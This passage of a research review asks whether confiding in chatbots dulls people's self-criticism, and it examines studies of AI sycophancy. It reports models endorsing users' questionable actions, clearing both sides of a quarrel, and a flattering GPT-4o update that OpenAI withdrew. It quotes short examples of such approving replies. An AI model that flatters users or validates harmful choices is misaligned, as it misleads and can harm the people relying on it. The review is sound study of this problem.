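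The evidence that images of eyes affect people is no stronger for judgment than for generosity, and judgment is closer to this report's subject. *Effect of artificial surveillance cues on reported moral judgment* reports four experiments in which images of eyes changed neither people's moral judgments nor how highly they rated their own good qualities.

Pictures of eyes probably have little effect on most people's behaviour, though they may discourage some bad behaviour in places where nobody is watching. Even a large effect would be only weak evidence about accountability, because people don't expect to have to explain their behaviour to a picture.

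### Reasoning as an outsider would

Better evidence comes from experiments on self-distancing, in which people deliberately look at their own troubles from outside. *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross, 2014) takes its name from the biblical king who gave wise advice to others but managed his own life badly. Grossmann and Kross asked people in romantic relationships to imagine either that their partner had cheated on them or that a close friend's partner had cheated on the friend, and then to reason about how things might develop. They scored the answers for how far people recognised the limits of their knowledge, considered other people's perspectives, and saw the possibility of compromise and change.

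Grossmann and Kross found that people reasoned more wisely about a friend's problem than about their own. In two further experiments, they told some participants to think about the situation in the first person and others to think about themselves in the third person, as an observer might. The gap disappeared among those who took the observer's view. The three experiments had 693 participants, and the results were similar for people aged 20 to 40 and 60 to 80.

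This result is more useful than a lower self-rating because the scores measure something close to what Martin's questions were getting Hannah to do. A change of viewpoint was also enough to produce it, without any audience, real or expected. But the participants were thinking about an imagined betrayal, and the scores measured how they reasoned, not whether they treated anyone better afterwards.

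Eli Finkel and colleagues (2013) tested a similar exercise on real quarrels in *A Brief Intervention to Promote Conflict Reappraisal Preserves Marital Quality Over Time*. They followed 120 married couples for two years, asking them every four months about their marriage and their most significant recent disagreement. Three times in the second year, half of the couples also spent seven minutes writing about the disagreement from the viewpoint of a neutral third party who wanted the best for everyone. Marital quality declined in both groups during the first year. In the second, it levelled off among the couples who did the writing but kept declining among the others.

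In both studies, the researchers had to tell people to take the outside view. Participants could reason like an impartial spectator, but when Grossmann and Kross didn't instruct them to, they tended not to do it for their own problems, where they most needed it. Hannah could have asked herself at eleven at night what a neutral friend of both sisters would make of her message, but nothing about the evening prompted her to. The thought of Saturday would have prompted her automatically.

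### Does the inner audience need upkeep?

If imagined audiences form early and last, a person could confide only in a chatbot for years and still anticipate roughly what a critical friend would say. If these audiences fade without use, the loss would be gradual and might be hard for the person to notice.

There is some evidence that childhood shapes the inner audience. In a 2006 study of 197 students by Irons, Gilbert and colleagues, those who remembered their parents as rejecting and overprotective tended to be more self-critical, and those who remembered warmth tended to be less self-critical. But these are correlations with memories, and self-critical people may remember their parents less kindly.

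Adults also seem to have a good idea of what others would think. *Do pride and shame track the evaluative psychology of audiences?* reports two preregistered replications in which the shame people expected to feel about an act or trait closely tracked how much less other people would value someone for it. The same held for pride and approval. This is about the best evidence that something like Mead's generalised other exists and is fairly accurate. But it does not show that people's sense of what others would think would stay accurate if they stopped telling others about their lives.

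Many young adolescents feel as if everyone were watching them, which psychologists call the imaginary audience. Ryan and Kuczkowski (1994) argue in *The Imaginary Audience* that this feeling normally diminishes by late adolescence if relationships with parents are secure. So one kind of inner audience can fade, but this is little evidence that an imagined critic fades when people stop confiding in others. The teenagers' feeling fades because they are secure, and it consists of self-consciousness rather than useful criticism.

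Baldwin's work suggests another possibility, that people keep many inner audiences and respond to whichever one is active. Baldwin and Fehr (1995) found that about 30% of people changed category when they retook a questionnaire about how they relate to others, a week to several months later. They suggest that the answers reflect whichever relationship is active in a person's mind at the time, not a fixed trait. In the 1987 experiment, picturing two relatives shifted the ratings. On this view, after months of nightly talks with a chatbot, Hannah would still remember how Martin thinks, but the chatbot's warm replies might come to mind first. That is an inference from a questionnaire and some small experiments, and nobody seems to have tested it with chatbots.

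Even a durable inner audience would probably have less effect than expecting to meet a real person. Tetlock's anonymous participants had presumably grown up with inner audiences like everyone else's, yet they wrote less complex thoughts than undecided people who expected to talk to a stranger. Similarly, the students who did not have to defend the grades they gave themselves graded more generously.

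The research lacks a study that follows people as they confide less in others. Researchers could ask participants to write down what a particular friend would say about a decision, then ask the friend, and repeat this over a year or two. If the predictions became less accurate, participants would be losing their ability to imagine the friend's response. If they could still predict the friend's objections when asked but had stopped thinking of them on their own, they would only be out of the habit. A reminder, perhaps even one from the chatbot, could help with that, but it would do much less for someone who no longer knew what the friend would say.

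## Do people treat an AI as someone they must answer to?

An imagined or expected audience restrains people only if they care what it thinks or what it might do. Most experiments suggest that people fear an AI's judgment less than a person's and lie to machines more readily. But this is a difference of degree, and people can feel answerable to an AI for promises they have made. No study appears to have tested whether people criticise their own views before explaining them to an AI.

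### Fear of an AI's judgment

*Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six experiments on emotional support after minor upsets, such as a rude remark, with 3,341 employed American adults. In a separate pilot survey, 199 people rated how capable they expected humans and AI systems to be of disapproving of people and forming bad impressions of them. On a 7-point scale, humans averaged 6.20 and AI 3.76. The gap is very large (d = 1.40), but 3.76 is close to the middle of the scale, so many people did not rule out that AI could judge them.

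The first three experiments measured fear of negative evaluation, the worry that a listener will think badly of the speaker. In the first, participants imagined that a traffic jam had made them half an hour late for work at a bookstore, and heard a recording of a rude supervisor. They then wrote about it to either a coworker or an AI system, and everyone heard the same recorded words of support. The second experiment added a stranger from a support hotline as a third possible listener. In the third, participants described a bad encounter from their own lives and got one live reply, written by either GPT-3.5 Turbo or another person. Afterwards, all participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they worried about things like the impression they had made.

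| Experiment | People | Human supporter | Fear after AI support | Fear after human support | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | Imagined coworker | 3.00 | 3.45 | −0.44 |
| 2 | 1,099 | Imagined coworker or hotline worker | 2.80 | 3.17 | −0.34 |
| 3 | 448 | Real stranger | 1.39 | 1.74 | −0.43 |

These effects are consistent and small to medium in size. In the live conversations, however, both averages were near the bottom of the scale, so people had little fear of either listener. The AI's replies in that experiment also left people in no better mood overall than the human replies did. In the second experiment, people feared the coworker's judgment no more than the stranger's, which is surprising if fear depends on how much the listener matters. But the coworker was imaginary, so participants had no friendship to lose.

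Only the third experiment compares fear of a real person with fear of a real AI. The last three experiments were about empathy and did not measure fear. They all used live conversations, but in two of them the supposed human was the same chatbot.

All the results are participants' own reports, given immediately after the exchange, so they don't show how long the difference lasts or whether it changes behaviour. Participants had also already read or heard a kind reply when they rated their fear, whereas expecting judgment affects people before anyone replies. The pilot survey is better evidence about that stage, but its questions were about AI in general rather than a conversation people were going to have.

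Raveendhran and Foulk also counted emotional words in people's messages in the third experiment. People used about as many words for anger, anxiety and sadness with the AI as with a human. The count can't show whether people left out their own part in the quarrel, as Hannah did.

### What people tell a machine

If people fear a machine's judgment less, we would expect them to tell it more. Raveendhran and Foulk cite an early study by Lucas and colleagues (2014), which found people more willing to disclose sensitive information to a virtual interviewer than to a human one. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), a paper on chatbots and voice assistants, describes a study in which people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to a human interviewer. The paper also mentions conflicting results.

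Several of the conflicting results come from Guy Laban, who studies how people open up to robots. Laban told Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, that in earlier work people had disclosed more to a human than to a robot or chatbot at a first meeting. In the newer study, 22 adults talked with two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. They wrote longer answers to Sam, even though most suspected that Sam was also a chatbot. But their answers to D12 were more emotional, and the sample was very small.

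*Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (Chiang, Laban and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed three experiments to compare what people said, rather than how much, when a human, a small humanoid robot and a smart speaker asked them personal questions. Across a total of 114 people, the topics and wording differed little between listeners. However, the questions largely determined the topics, so people had little chance to avoid a subject.

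The sensitivity of the subject may explain some of the disagreement. Laban asked about subjects such as work, social life and personal goals, which most people can discuss with a stranger without embarrassment. People may say more to a human on such subjects because a human seems more interested, but prefer a machine when they have something to hide. Zhou and Li (2024) found roughly this pattern in three marketing experiments, reported in *The influence of communicating agent on users' willingness to interact*. Chatbots made people more willing to interact by reducing their concern about how they came across, and the effect was stronger when the information was sensitive and among people who worried more about their public image.

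### Lying to a machine

Lies are easier to compare than disclosures because researchers can estimate how many lies people tell. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) asked 468 students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times at home and report the results, and paid them two Swiss francs for each win they reported. Nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied, but honest students would win half their tosses on average. If a group reports 62% wins, they must have misreported about 24% of their losing tosses (2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24).

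Students who reported to a person on a voice call misreported about 8% of their losses, and those who typed to a person in a chat misreported 12%. Students who reported to a recorded voice misreported 20%, and those who used an online form misreported 23%, so hearing a human voice made little difference if no human was listening.

This is some of the best evidence on whether people expect a machine to judge them, because the students knew how they would report before they tossed the coin. They also knew that nobody would ask them to explain their results, so the prospect of a stranger hearing them seems to have been enough to restrain those who reported to a person. This group was particularly reluctant to report suspicious luck. About 5.5% of people should get eight or more wins by chance, but 8.4% of those who reported to a person claimed to have done so, compared with 20.9% of those who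 reported to a machine.

In a second experiment, Maréchal and colleagues let other students choose between the call and the form. Those who had claimed more wins in an earlier round were more likely to choose the form, by about four percentage points for each extra win. If the same is true of confiding, people may turn to a chatbot most often when a friend's questions would expose flaws in their story.

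But a form and a recording cannot hold a conversation, and the researchers collected these data in 2013 and 2014. *Would I lie to you?* (Biener and Waeber, 2024) reports a similar experiment with a chatbot. Signs that the listener had a mind of its own made people more honest with humans but not with chatbots, and when those signs were present, people were more honest with a human than with the chatbot. However, people were as honest on an ordinary online form as in a chat with a human, which contradicts the Zurich experiment.

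In *No one is watching*, Espartel, Rohden and Araújo (2026) asked 128 people to imagine that a shop had accidentally given them an extra £200 off a computer. On a 7-point scale, people's intention to keep the money averaged 5.41 when they were dealing with an AI agent and 4.74 with an employee. These averages imply an effect size (d) of about 0.36. People felt less judged by the AI, and this statistically accounted for the difference. The evidence is fairly weak because the choice was hypothetical and the p-value was 0.048, just under the usual cut-off.

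In a later experiment, Espartel and colleagues had some people first write about a time when they worried that someone was judging them. This did not make them feel more judged by the AI. Reminding people of judgment in general may therefore do little if they do not believe the listener can judge them.

People respond to an AI that has power over them. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, used a game in which participants earned more by reporting a higher number, but risked a penalty if an auditor checked the report. When the rules for checking were clear, participants cheated no more with a machine auditor than with a human one. When the rules were unclear, they exaggerated more with the machine. Fewer told small lies, and they tended either to tell the truth or to claim the maximum. One possible reason is that a small lie helps people look honest, which matters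 less when the auditor is a machine.

In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) studied how people present themselves when an AI helps decide whether to select them, such as for a job. They found that people presented themselves as more analytical because they believed an AI would value this, much as people conform to a human audience whose views they know. The AI clearly worked as an audience, but it made people more strategic, which is different from making them more self-critical.

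### Promises to an AI coach

*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) provides the best evidence that people feel answerable to a conversational AI. The researchers randomly assigned 517 working adults in Britain and the United States to one of three ways of setting career goals for the coming month. One group talked for about 22 minutes with "Leon", an AI career coach that ran on the Claude Sonnet model. Another answered written questions on similar topics, and the third only typed in their goals. Two weeks later, the researchers asked participants how much progress they had made. The analysis covered the 323 people who completed both sessions and passed the attention checks.

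Right after setting their goals, people rated how much they agreed with statements such as that the system would hold them accountable for achieving those goals. Leon's group felt more accountable than the questionnaire group (d = 0.43) and the group without support (d = 0.68). But the reported figures imply that Leon's group averaged only about 4 on a 7-point scale, so on the whole they neither agreed nor disagreed.

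Leon's group reported average progress of 3.45 out of 7, compared with 3.34 in the questionnaire group and 3.02 in the unsupported group. Leon's group therefore did better than the unsupported group (d = 0.33), but its advantage over the questionnaire group was tiny and could easily be chance (d = 0.08). In the Leon and questionnaire groups, people who felt more accountable reported more progress, and in a statistical model, the accountability that Leon added accounted for a gain of about 0.15 points. But the researchers did not vary accountability on its own. People who were already determined to reach their goals may have both felt more accountable and made more progress.

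Dropout may also have skewed the comparison with the questionnaire. Participants had to spend at least 20 minutes on the questions, and 53 of them gave up during that first session, out of 84 across the whole study. Those who finished may have been unusually motivated, which would have made the questionnaire look better. The study also had no human coach, so it can't show whether Leon made people feel as accountable as a person would have.

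### Keeping a promise and being judged

These findings are compatible because Schimpf and colleagues asked whether people felt answerable for reaching a goal, while Raveendhran and Foulk asked whether people worried about what the listener thought of them. Suppose Hannah tells a chatbot on Sunday that she will phone Beth by Wednesday, and it offers to ask her on Thursday how the call went. She might well phone partly because she does not want to type "I didn't," even if she does not care whether the chatbot thinks she is a good sister.

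An AI coach can follow up on a promise with only a record of it and a time to ask. But Hannah prepared for Saturday partly because she cared what Martin thought of her, and because he might repeat the story to friends who have known both sisters since school. An ordinary chatbot has no connection to these people or influence with them. If its questions become uncomfortable, Hannah can close the window and start again with a version of events that is kinder to her.

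In this respect, Hannah is like the students who defended their essay grades anonymously. Having to do so made little difference to how generously they marked themselves. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot may have her name and a record of what she said last month. If she worries about who at the company can read the conversation, she fears a human audience rather than the chatbot.

The trial also tested a different stage of a decision, because Leon's users felt answerable for carrying out a plan. The measures do not show whether they examined their reasons for it more critically. People can be conscientious about a bad plan, so if Hannah had told the chatbot she would cut Beth off by the end of the week, feeling accountable to it could have made her more likely to send the message.

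The experiments give moderate support to the claim that an AI is a weaker audience than a person, at least for judgments of character. They do not support the stronger claim that it is no audience at all. In most of them, people were also using the system for the first time. Someone who has talked to the same companion character every night for a year may care a good deal about its opinion. They may also care less, if they have come to expect no criticism because the character is always warm.

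### What people gain from a listener who does not judge

Fear of judgment makes people careful, but it also makes them hide things. Someone who is drinking too much may tell friends everything is fine, and the friends then give advice based on a false account. Martin's questions wouldn't help Hannah much if she were too ashamed to tell him what she had called Beth.

*LLMs for health* (2026) cites earlier research in which people found chatbots the least acceptable source for medical consultations in general, but more acceptable for stigmatised conditions than for others. It also cites a finding that people who saw more stigma in a condition were more willing to tell a chatbot about it. For someone who would otherwise tell nobody about an infection or an addiction, a chatbot that suggests seeing a doctor could do a lot of good.

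People also tell companion apps about serious problems. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) analysed chat histories that users donated. Of the conversations in which users revealed the most about themselves, 60.8% involved emotional distress, 18.0% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use. The figures do not show whether these users had also told a person, or whether they felt better for telling the AI. The paper warns that such disclosure may be a sign of vulnerability and may not bring the benefits of confiding in a person.

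The case for a private listener is perhaps clearest when the danger comes from someone close. Suppose a woman's husband hits her, and most of her friends are his friends too. If she tells one of them, the news may reach him, or the friend may ask what she did to provoke him. The connections that make Martin a useful check on Hannah would make it dangerous for this woman to confide in her friends. She may already have spent years criticising herself, and more criticism would not improve her judgment. She could tell an AI what is happening without an immediate risk of gossip, provided her husband can't read her phone. None of the experiments above measured disclosure of abuse, so this benefit is inferred from the situation, and its size is unknown.

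The same lack of fear can make people more candid or less honest, depending on what they have to gain. Someone with a shameful secret has less reason to lie to a chatbot than to friends, but someone who wants approval has more reason to be honest with a friend, who might notice what is missing from the story. When Hannah goes to the chatbot for sympathy, she risks little by leaving out whatever weakens her case. If she went because she privately feared she had been cruel, she might admit more to it than to Martin.

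Less fear might even help after a decision. In the experiment on political opinions, the more anxious participants thought in simpler terms when they had already taken a position and had to defend it to a conservative. Hannah might therefore find it easier to admit to a chatbot than to Martin that the message was a mistake. This is speculative, since those participants were anxious about a human listener.

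### The missing experiment

No study appears to have directly tested this by measuring pre-emptive self-criticism in people who are about to explain themselves to an AI. Such a study could score the integrative complexity of people's thoughts or count the objections they raise against themselves. Existing studies measured related things, such as fear after a reply, willingness to disclose, lies about coins and commitment to goals.

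Researchers could adapt the 1989 experiment fairly easily. They could ask people to think of a real conflict they had not yet decided how to handle, and tell them that they would soon have to explain their side to a stranger, to an AI, or to nobody. Everyone would first write down their thoughts. The AI would be working as an audience if people who expected to talk to it wrote thoughts as complex as those of people who expected the stranger, but not if their thoughts resembled those of people who expected to talk to nobody.

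The AI group would need to be divided further, so that some people expect an AI that agrees with its users and others expect one whose views they don't know. A human audience whose views are known and friendly also does little to make people's thinking more complex, so without this comparison researchers couldn't tell whether a poor result came from the AI's agreeableness or from its being an AI. They should also compare new users with people who have confided in a chatbot for months, and include a friend as well as a stranger. Someone like Hannah would otherwise talk to Martin, but experiments have compared machines almost entirely with strangers.

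## Are AI confidants more agreeable than human ones, and why?

Someone who doesn't fear an AI's judgment could still learn from its objections, but in tests from 2025, chatbots objected far less often than strangers on the internet did. Nobody appears to have made the same comparison with friends, though a chatbot is more likely to replace a friend than a stranger. Some newer models are less agreeable, but the improvement is uneven.

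### How often chatbots approve

Before running their experiments on people, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, on three collections of text:

- 3,027 requests for everyday advice.
- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had answered yes to all of these.
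- 6,560 statements in which people mention doing or planning something questionable, such as faking a former supervisor's signature.

The researchers picked Reddit posts on which the human verdict had gone against the poster, so the human approval rate is 0% by design, though individual readers probably disagreed with some of those verdicts. When the models had to give a one-word verdict, they found the poster not at fault in 51% of cases on average. When they could answer at length, they approved slightly more often, in 56% of cases. One poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins. A human commenter replied that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable."

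For the other two collections, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the replies into those that explicitly approved of what the user had done, explicitly disapproved, approved only by implication, or did neither. They then calculated an endorsement rate from the explicit replies alone:

endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies)

The models endorsed 47% of the questionable actions on average, from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek. This shows that models will approve of bad ideas, but not that people would approve of fewer, because the statements had no human replies for comparison. Each statement was also a single sentence taken out of a longer post.

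On everyday advice, the preprint by Cheng and colleagues lists rates of 39% for humans and about 87% on average for the models. The published paper gives the models' rate as 48% higher, which therefore means 48 percentage points, and the models' rate was more than double the human one.

This rate leaves out replies that took no explicit position, which were more than half of each model's answers and about two thirds of the human ones. By the preprint's counts, the models explicitly approved in about 25% of all replies and humans in about 12%. The models explicitly disapproved in about 3% and humans in about 19%. These figures are rough, because the two people who checked the labels often disagreed about which replies were neutral and which approved by implication. But they suggest that the chatbots differed from people more in how rarely they disapproved than in how often they approved. Hannah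 would mostly miss the objections, which could have changed her mind.

### Both sides of the same quarrel

*ELEPHANT*, by several of the same researchers, tests whether the models have more lenient morals than Reddit users. The researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers Reddit had judged to be in the right, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view. Each model then gave a verdict on both versions without being told that they were connected. A lenient judge with consistent standards might forgive many people, but should not usually decide that each party to the same quarrel was right to blame the other.

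On average, the models cleared both sides in 48% of the conflicts. The averages hide large differences, as these six models show:

| Model | Endorsed users on everyday advice | Endorsed questionable actions | Cleared both sides of a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 79% | 29% | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80% | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 67% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 71% | 65% |
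| Llama-3-8B | 91% | 59% | 68% |

A model that tossed a coin for each verdict would clear both sides of a conflict of blame 25% of the time. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 did so less often, so their verdicts depended at least partly on the conflict itself. Llama and DeepSeek mostly sided with whoever was talking.

One weakness of the test is that GPT-4o wrote the second version of every story and may have made the person at fault more sympathetic than they deserved. *ELEPHANT* assumes that a human would back only one side, but a human who read only the second version might believe it too. If Beth told the same chatbot about a sister who called her a parasite after a winter of hospital runs, it would probably comfort her as warmly as it comforted Hannah, but so would many people who had heard only from Beth.

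### Strangers are not friends

The human answers in these studies came mainly from popular Reddit comments, with a few from professional advice columnists. Cheng and colleagues report that their results held up when they used the judgments of paid online workers instead, but those workers were also strangers. Strangers lose nothing by being harsh, and on Reddit they may even win votes for it. When one person wrote about growing close to a younger man at work, a commenter replied, "You're not just selfish. You're deluded." Given the same story, Claude praised the writer's integrity for keeping a distance. Most friends would probably be less harsh than the commenter and less approving than Claude.

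Friends have good reasons to be gentler than strangers on Reddit. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, cite research showing that people regularly soften difficult truths and tell white lies to protect their relationships. They add that it is harder to be brutally honest with a friend who is struggling.

People also want approval from those close to them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, asked 228 people to describe a personal situation and rate how much they would value different kinds of support. Some rated support from a person close to them and others rated support from an AI. The first group placed more value on understanding and care (d = 0.77) and on validation (d = 0.64), but about the same value on practical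 advice. These ratings don't show how much of this support friends actually give, but a friend who gave it would look much more agreeable than the average Reddit commenter.

No study appears to have measured how often friends take a person's side in conflicts like these, so the gap between a chatbot and a friend could be large or close to zero. The missing comparison is a particular problem for *ELEPHANT*'s measure of emotional validation, such as telling users that their feelings make sense. The models offered it in 72% of replies to everyday questions and humans in 22%, but a good friend might offer it as often as the models. The rarity of explicit disapproval from the models is more worrying, because a friend can sympathize and still point out a mistake. Martin could tell Hannah that he would have been furious too, and still tell her not to send the message.

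Friends might not do well on the two-sided test either. Beth may have a friend as loyal as Hannah's colleague Dana, and the two friends would always tell both sisters they were not at fault. *ELEPHANT* argues that human confidants avoid excessive approval because they have to live with the consequences for everyone involved. That is true of Martin, who will see Beth again, but hardly of Dana. An agreeable chatbot therefore probably objects much less than Martin would and about as little as Dana. How much pushback a person loses by confiding in a chatbot depends a lot on whether their friends know the other people involved.

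### The replies people prefer

People tend to prefer agreeable replies. In experiments on interpersonal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones. Participants also trusted the affirming AI more and rated their likelihood of returning to it with similar questions 13% higher.

Participants do not seem to have seen this as flattery. In written comments after their conversations, about 7% of those who talked to the agreeable AI described it as objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those who talked to the disapproving one. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* suggests that wording may be part of the reason, since the models rarely told users outright that they were right. When a user asked about having deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, one model excused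 the behavior in language that sounds like analysis, replying that the actions, "while unconventional," seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

These experiments can't show that people prefer agreement to balance, because they compared the agreeable AI with one instructed to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Many people would rate that AI poorly even if they didn't much want praise.

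Ibrahim and colleagues offered a fairer choice in their fifth study, in which 500 people each briefly discussed a personal situation with three AIs. One was agreeable, one gave several perspectives without taking sides, and one challenged the user's views. The AIs were unlabeled and appeared in random order. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of people chose the agreeable AI, compared with the third expected by chance.

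People who chose the agreeable AI were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI more often said that it was objective. Many people therefore seem to know that they are choosing comfort over criticism, at least when they can compare the two.

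A majority preferred the AI that simply agreed with them, but about 45% preferred one that did not. Each conversation lasted only three turns. After a month, people might tire of constant agreement, or they might grow used to it and find the other two AIs hard to tolerate.

### How models learn to agree

After a model has learned to write, developers usually train it further to produce the kinds of replies that people prefer. If people rate agreeable replies more highly, this training may make the model agreeable without the developer intending it. *ELEPHANT* examined several collections of replies used for this training and found that the preferred replies were more validating and less direct than the rejected ones. The differences were small, but training repeats their effect over many examples. In one set of advice questions, 38% of preferred replies validated the user, compared with 33%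 of rejected ones.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, encourage impulsive actions and feed their anger. It began to withdraw the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's update to its model added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had been keeping flattery in check. The company's tests before release did not catch the problem because none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried it liked it. They liked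 it partly because it flattered them, so their approval was poor evidence that the update was good.

Ratings are probably not the whole explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models as base models, which have only learned to continue text, then after training on example answers, and again after training on preferences. On the measures from *ELEPHANT*, the base models scored between 41% and 53%. They scored between 75% and 84% after the example answers, and between 74% and 87% after preference training. Nearly all of the increase came before preference training. Across three tests of sycophancy, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of about four percentage points.

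Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples may matter more than users' tastes. Their evidence is good for the models they tested, but those were far smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude and were not trained on millions of thumbs-up clicks from a live product. Users' tastes could also shape the training examples themselves. OpenAI notes that some of its example answers come from existing models, and if earlier ratings had made those models agreeable, new models would learn to be agreeable from their answers. Both explanations could be right if example answers first make a model agreeable and user ratings can then make it much more so, as they seem to have done in April 2025.

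### Warmth, memory and characters made to order

Developers also make models more agreeable when they try to make them friendly. Ibrahim and colleagues took real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style, and trained five models on the result. They then asked both the original and warmer versions factual and medical questions. The warmer models' error rates were about 7 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and to about 12 points when users said they were sad.

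Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, blunt style. These models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and sometimes fell by as much as 13, which makes warmth itself the likely cause. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

The experiments measured agreement with false statements, and a model that accepts a user's mistake about a capital city might still be frank about a quarrel. *ELEPHANT* found that agreement about facts and agreement about personal matters do not always go together. Gemini was the least sycophantic model it tested, although an earlier test of factual agreement had ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic. The result for sad users is still a concern for AI confidants, because people often confide when they are upset. A warm model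 seems least reliable with a user like Hannah, who is writing at eleven at night after a fight with her sister.

Less is known about the effect of memory. OpenAI has seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but has no evidence that it does so in general. If Hannah has complained about Beth on twenty earlier evenings, a chatbot that remembers every complaint might treat Beth's selfishness as an established fact. An old friend would remember the complaints too, but may have noticed that Hannah tends to make them when she is tired.

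Users of companion apps can also design the listener. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five popular apps, reports that users can set a character's gender, age and background story, and even write its "thoughts." A user could create a stern critic, but could also create a partner who never disagrees. The evaluation also found many features borrowed from games and many "dark patterns," meaning designs that steer people into doing things they might not otherwise choose. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that sycophancy may be hard to remove from such products because companies earn more when people keep talking.

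*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) reports conversations between nine invented users and two companion apps, Replika and Character.AI. On Character.AI, 35.7% of the replies were harmful. Harm was most common when the character supported and echoed a user who had expressed a risky intention or a harmful belief. Open hostility was much less of a problem. The invented users said more troubling things than most real users do, so the figure doesn't estimate how often replies are harmful in everyday use. The test also had no human listeners, and it doesn't show whether companion apps are more agreeable than general assistants. A comparison of those two kinds of AI would be useful but seems to be missing.

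### Where agreeableness has fallen

The 11 models in the 2025 tests are now old, and companies have since worked on the problem. The most detailed company report, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, with higher rates in conversations about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). In a typical failure, Claude agreed that a partner or relative was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

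Claude was also sycophantic more often when users objected to its answers, in 18% of those conversations compared with 9% of the others. Users objected most often when the subject was relationships. So even when a chatbot pushes back, a user who keeps arguing has a fair chance of getting the answer they wanted.

Anthropic used these patterns to create training examples for its next models. It then gave the new models real conversations in which earlier versions had already been sycophantic, to test whether they would change course. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot say how much of the reduction came from the new examples, since much else had changed between the models. The company also ran the evaluation itself, using another version of Claude as the judge.

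Anthropic's 25% and the 51% from Reddit come from different kinds of cases, so the difference doesn't show that the problem has halved. Cheng and colleagues chose posts whose writers were in the wrong, while many people who ask Claude about a relationship have done nothing wrong. Among those who are in the wrong, the rate of sycophancy could be well above 25%.

OpenAI's models have become less sycophantic in some ways. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, describe an earlier study that scored how strongly ChatGPT praised users over long conversations. The average score fell from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5. GPT-5 also absolved both sides of a conflict about half as often as GPT-4o in the *ELEPHANT* test.

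But GPT-5 did worse on another of *ELEPHANT*'s measures, which counted how often models went along with a doubtful assumption in a statement such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me." GPT-4o did so in 84% of cases and GPT-5 in 95%, the highest rate of all 11 models. Training a model to stop gushing may not change this habit, which caused the harm in Hannah's conversation.

AI models as a whole have not clearly become less agreeable. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found no significant trend in either direction since 2024. Every model it tested gave users more points for their position than against it.

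Users may also see more sycophancy than most researchers do. Nearly all studies test models through an API, a connection meant for developers, rather than the apps and websites the public uses. Companies often give the public versions extra instructions about tone and features such as memory. Klem and Peters put the same conflicts to both versions of four recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and found that the public versions were generally more sycophantic. DeepSeek was an exception on the two-sided test, where its developer version cleared both parties in 82.3% of conflicts and its public version did so in 43%. *ELEPHANT* found a lower figure, 65%, for the developer version of an older DeepSeek model. How a DeepSeek chatbot would treat Hannah's story therefore depends on which version she used, though even the public one would often have told both sisters that they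 were right.

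## What does one conversation with an agreeable AI do to judgment?

After one conversation with an agreeable AI, people feel more in the right about a conflict and less obliged to make amends than people who talked to a disapproving AI. There is good evidence for this difference, but much less evidence that an agreeable AI leaves people's judgment worse than a neutral conversation or no conversation would.

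Most of what is known comes from three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, with 2,405 participants in total. Studies 2a and 2b used written scenarios, and Study 3 used conflicts from participants' own lives.

### Four quarrels from Reddit

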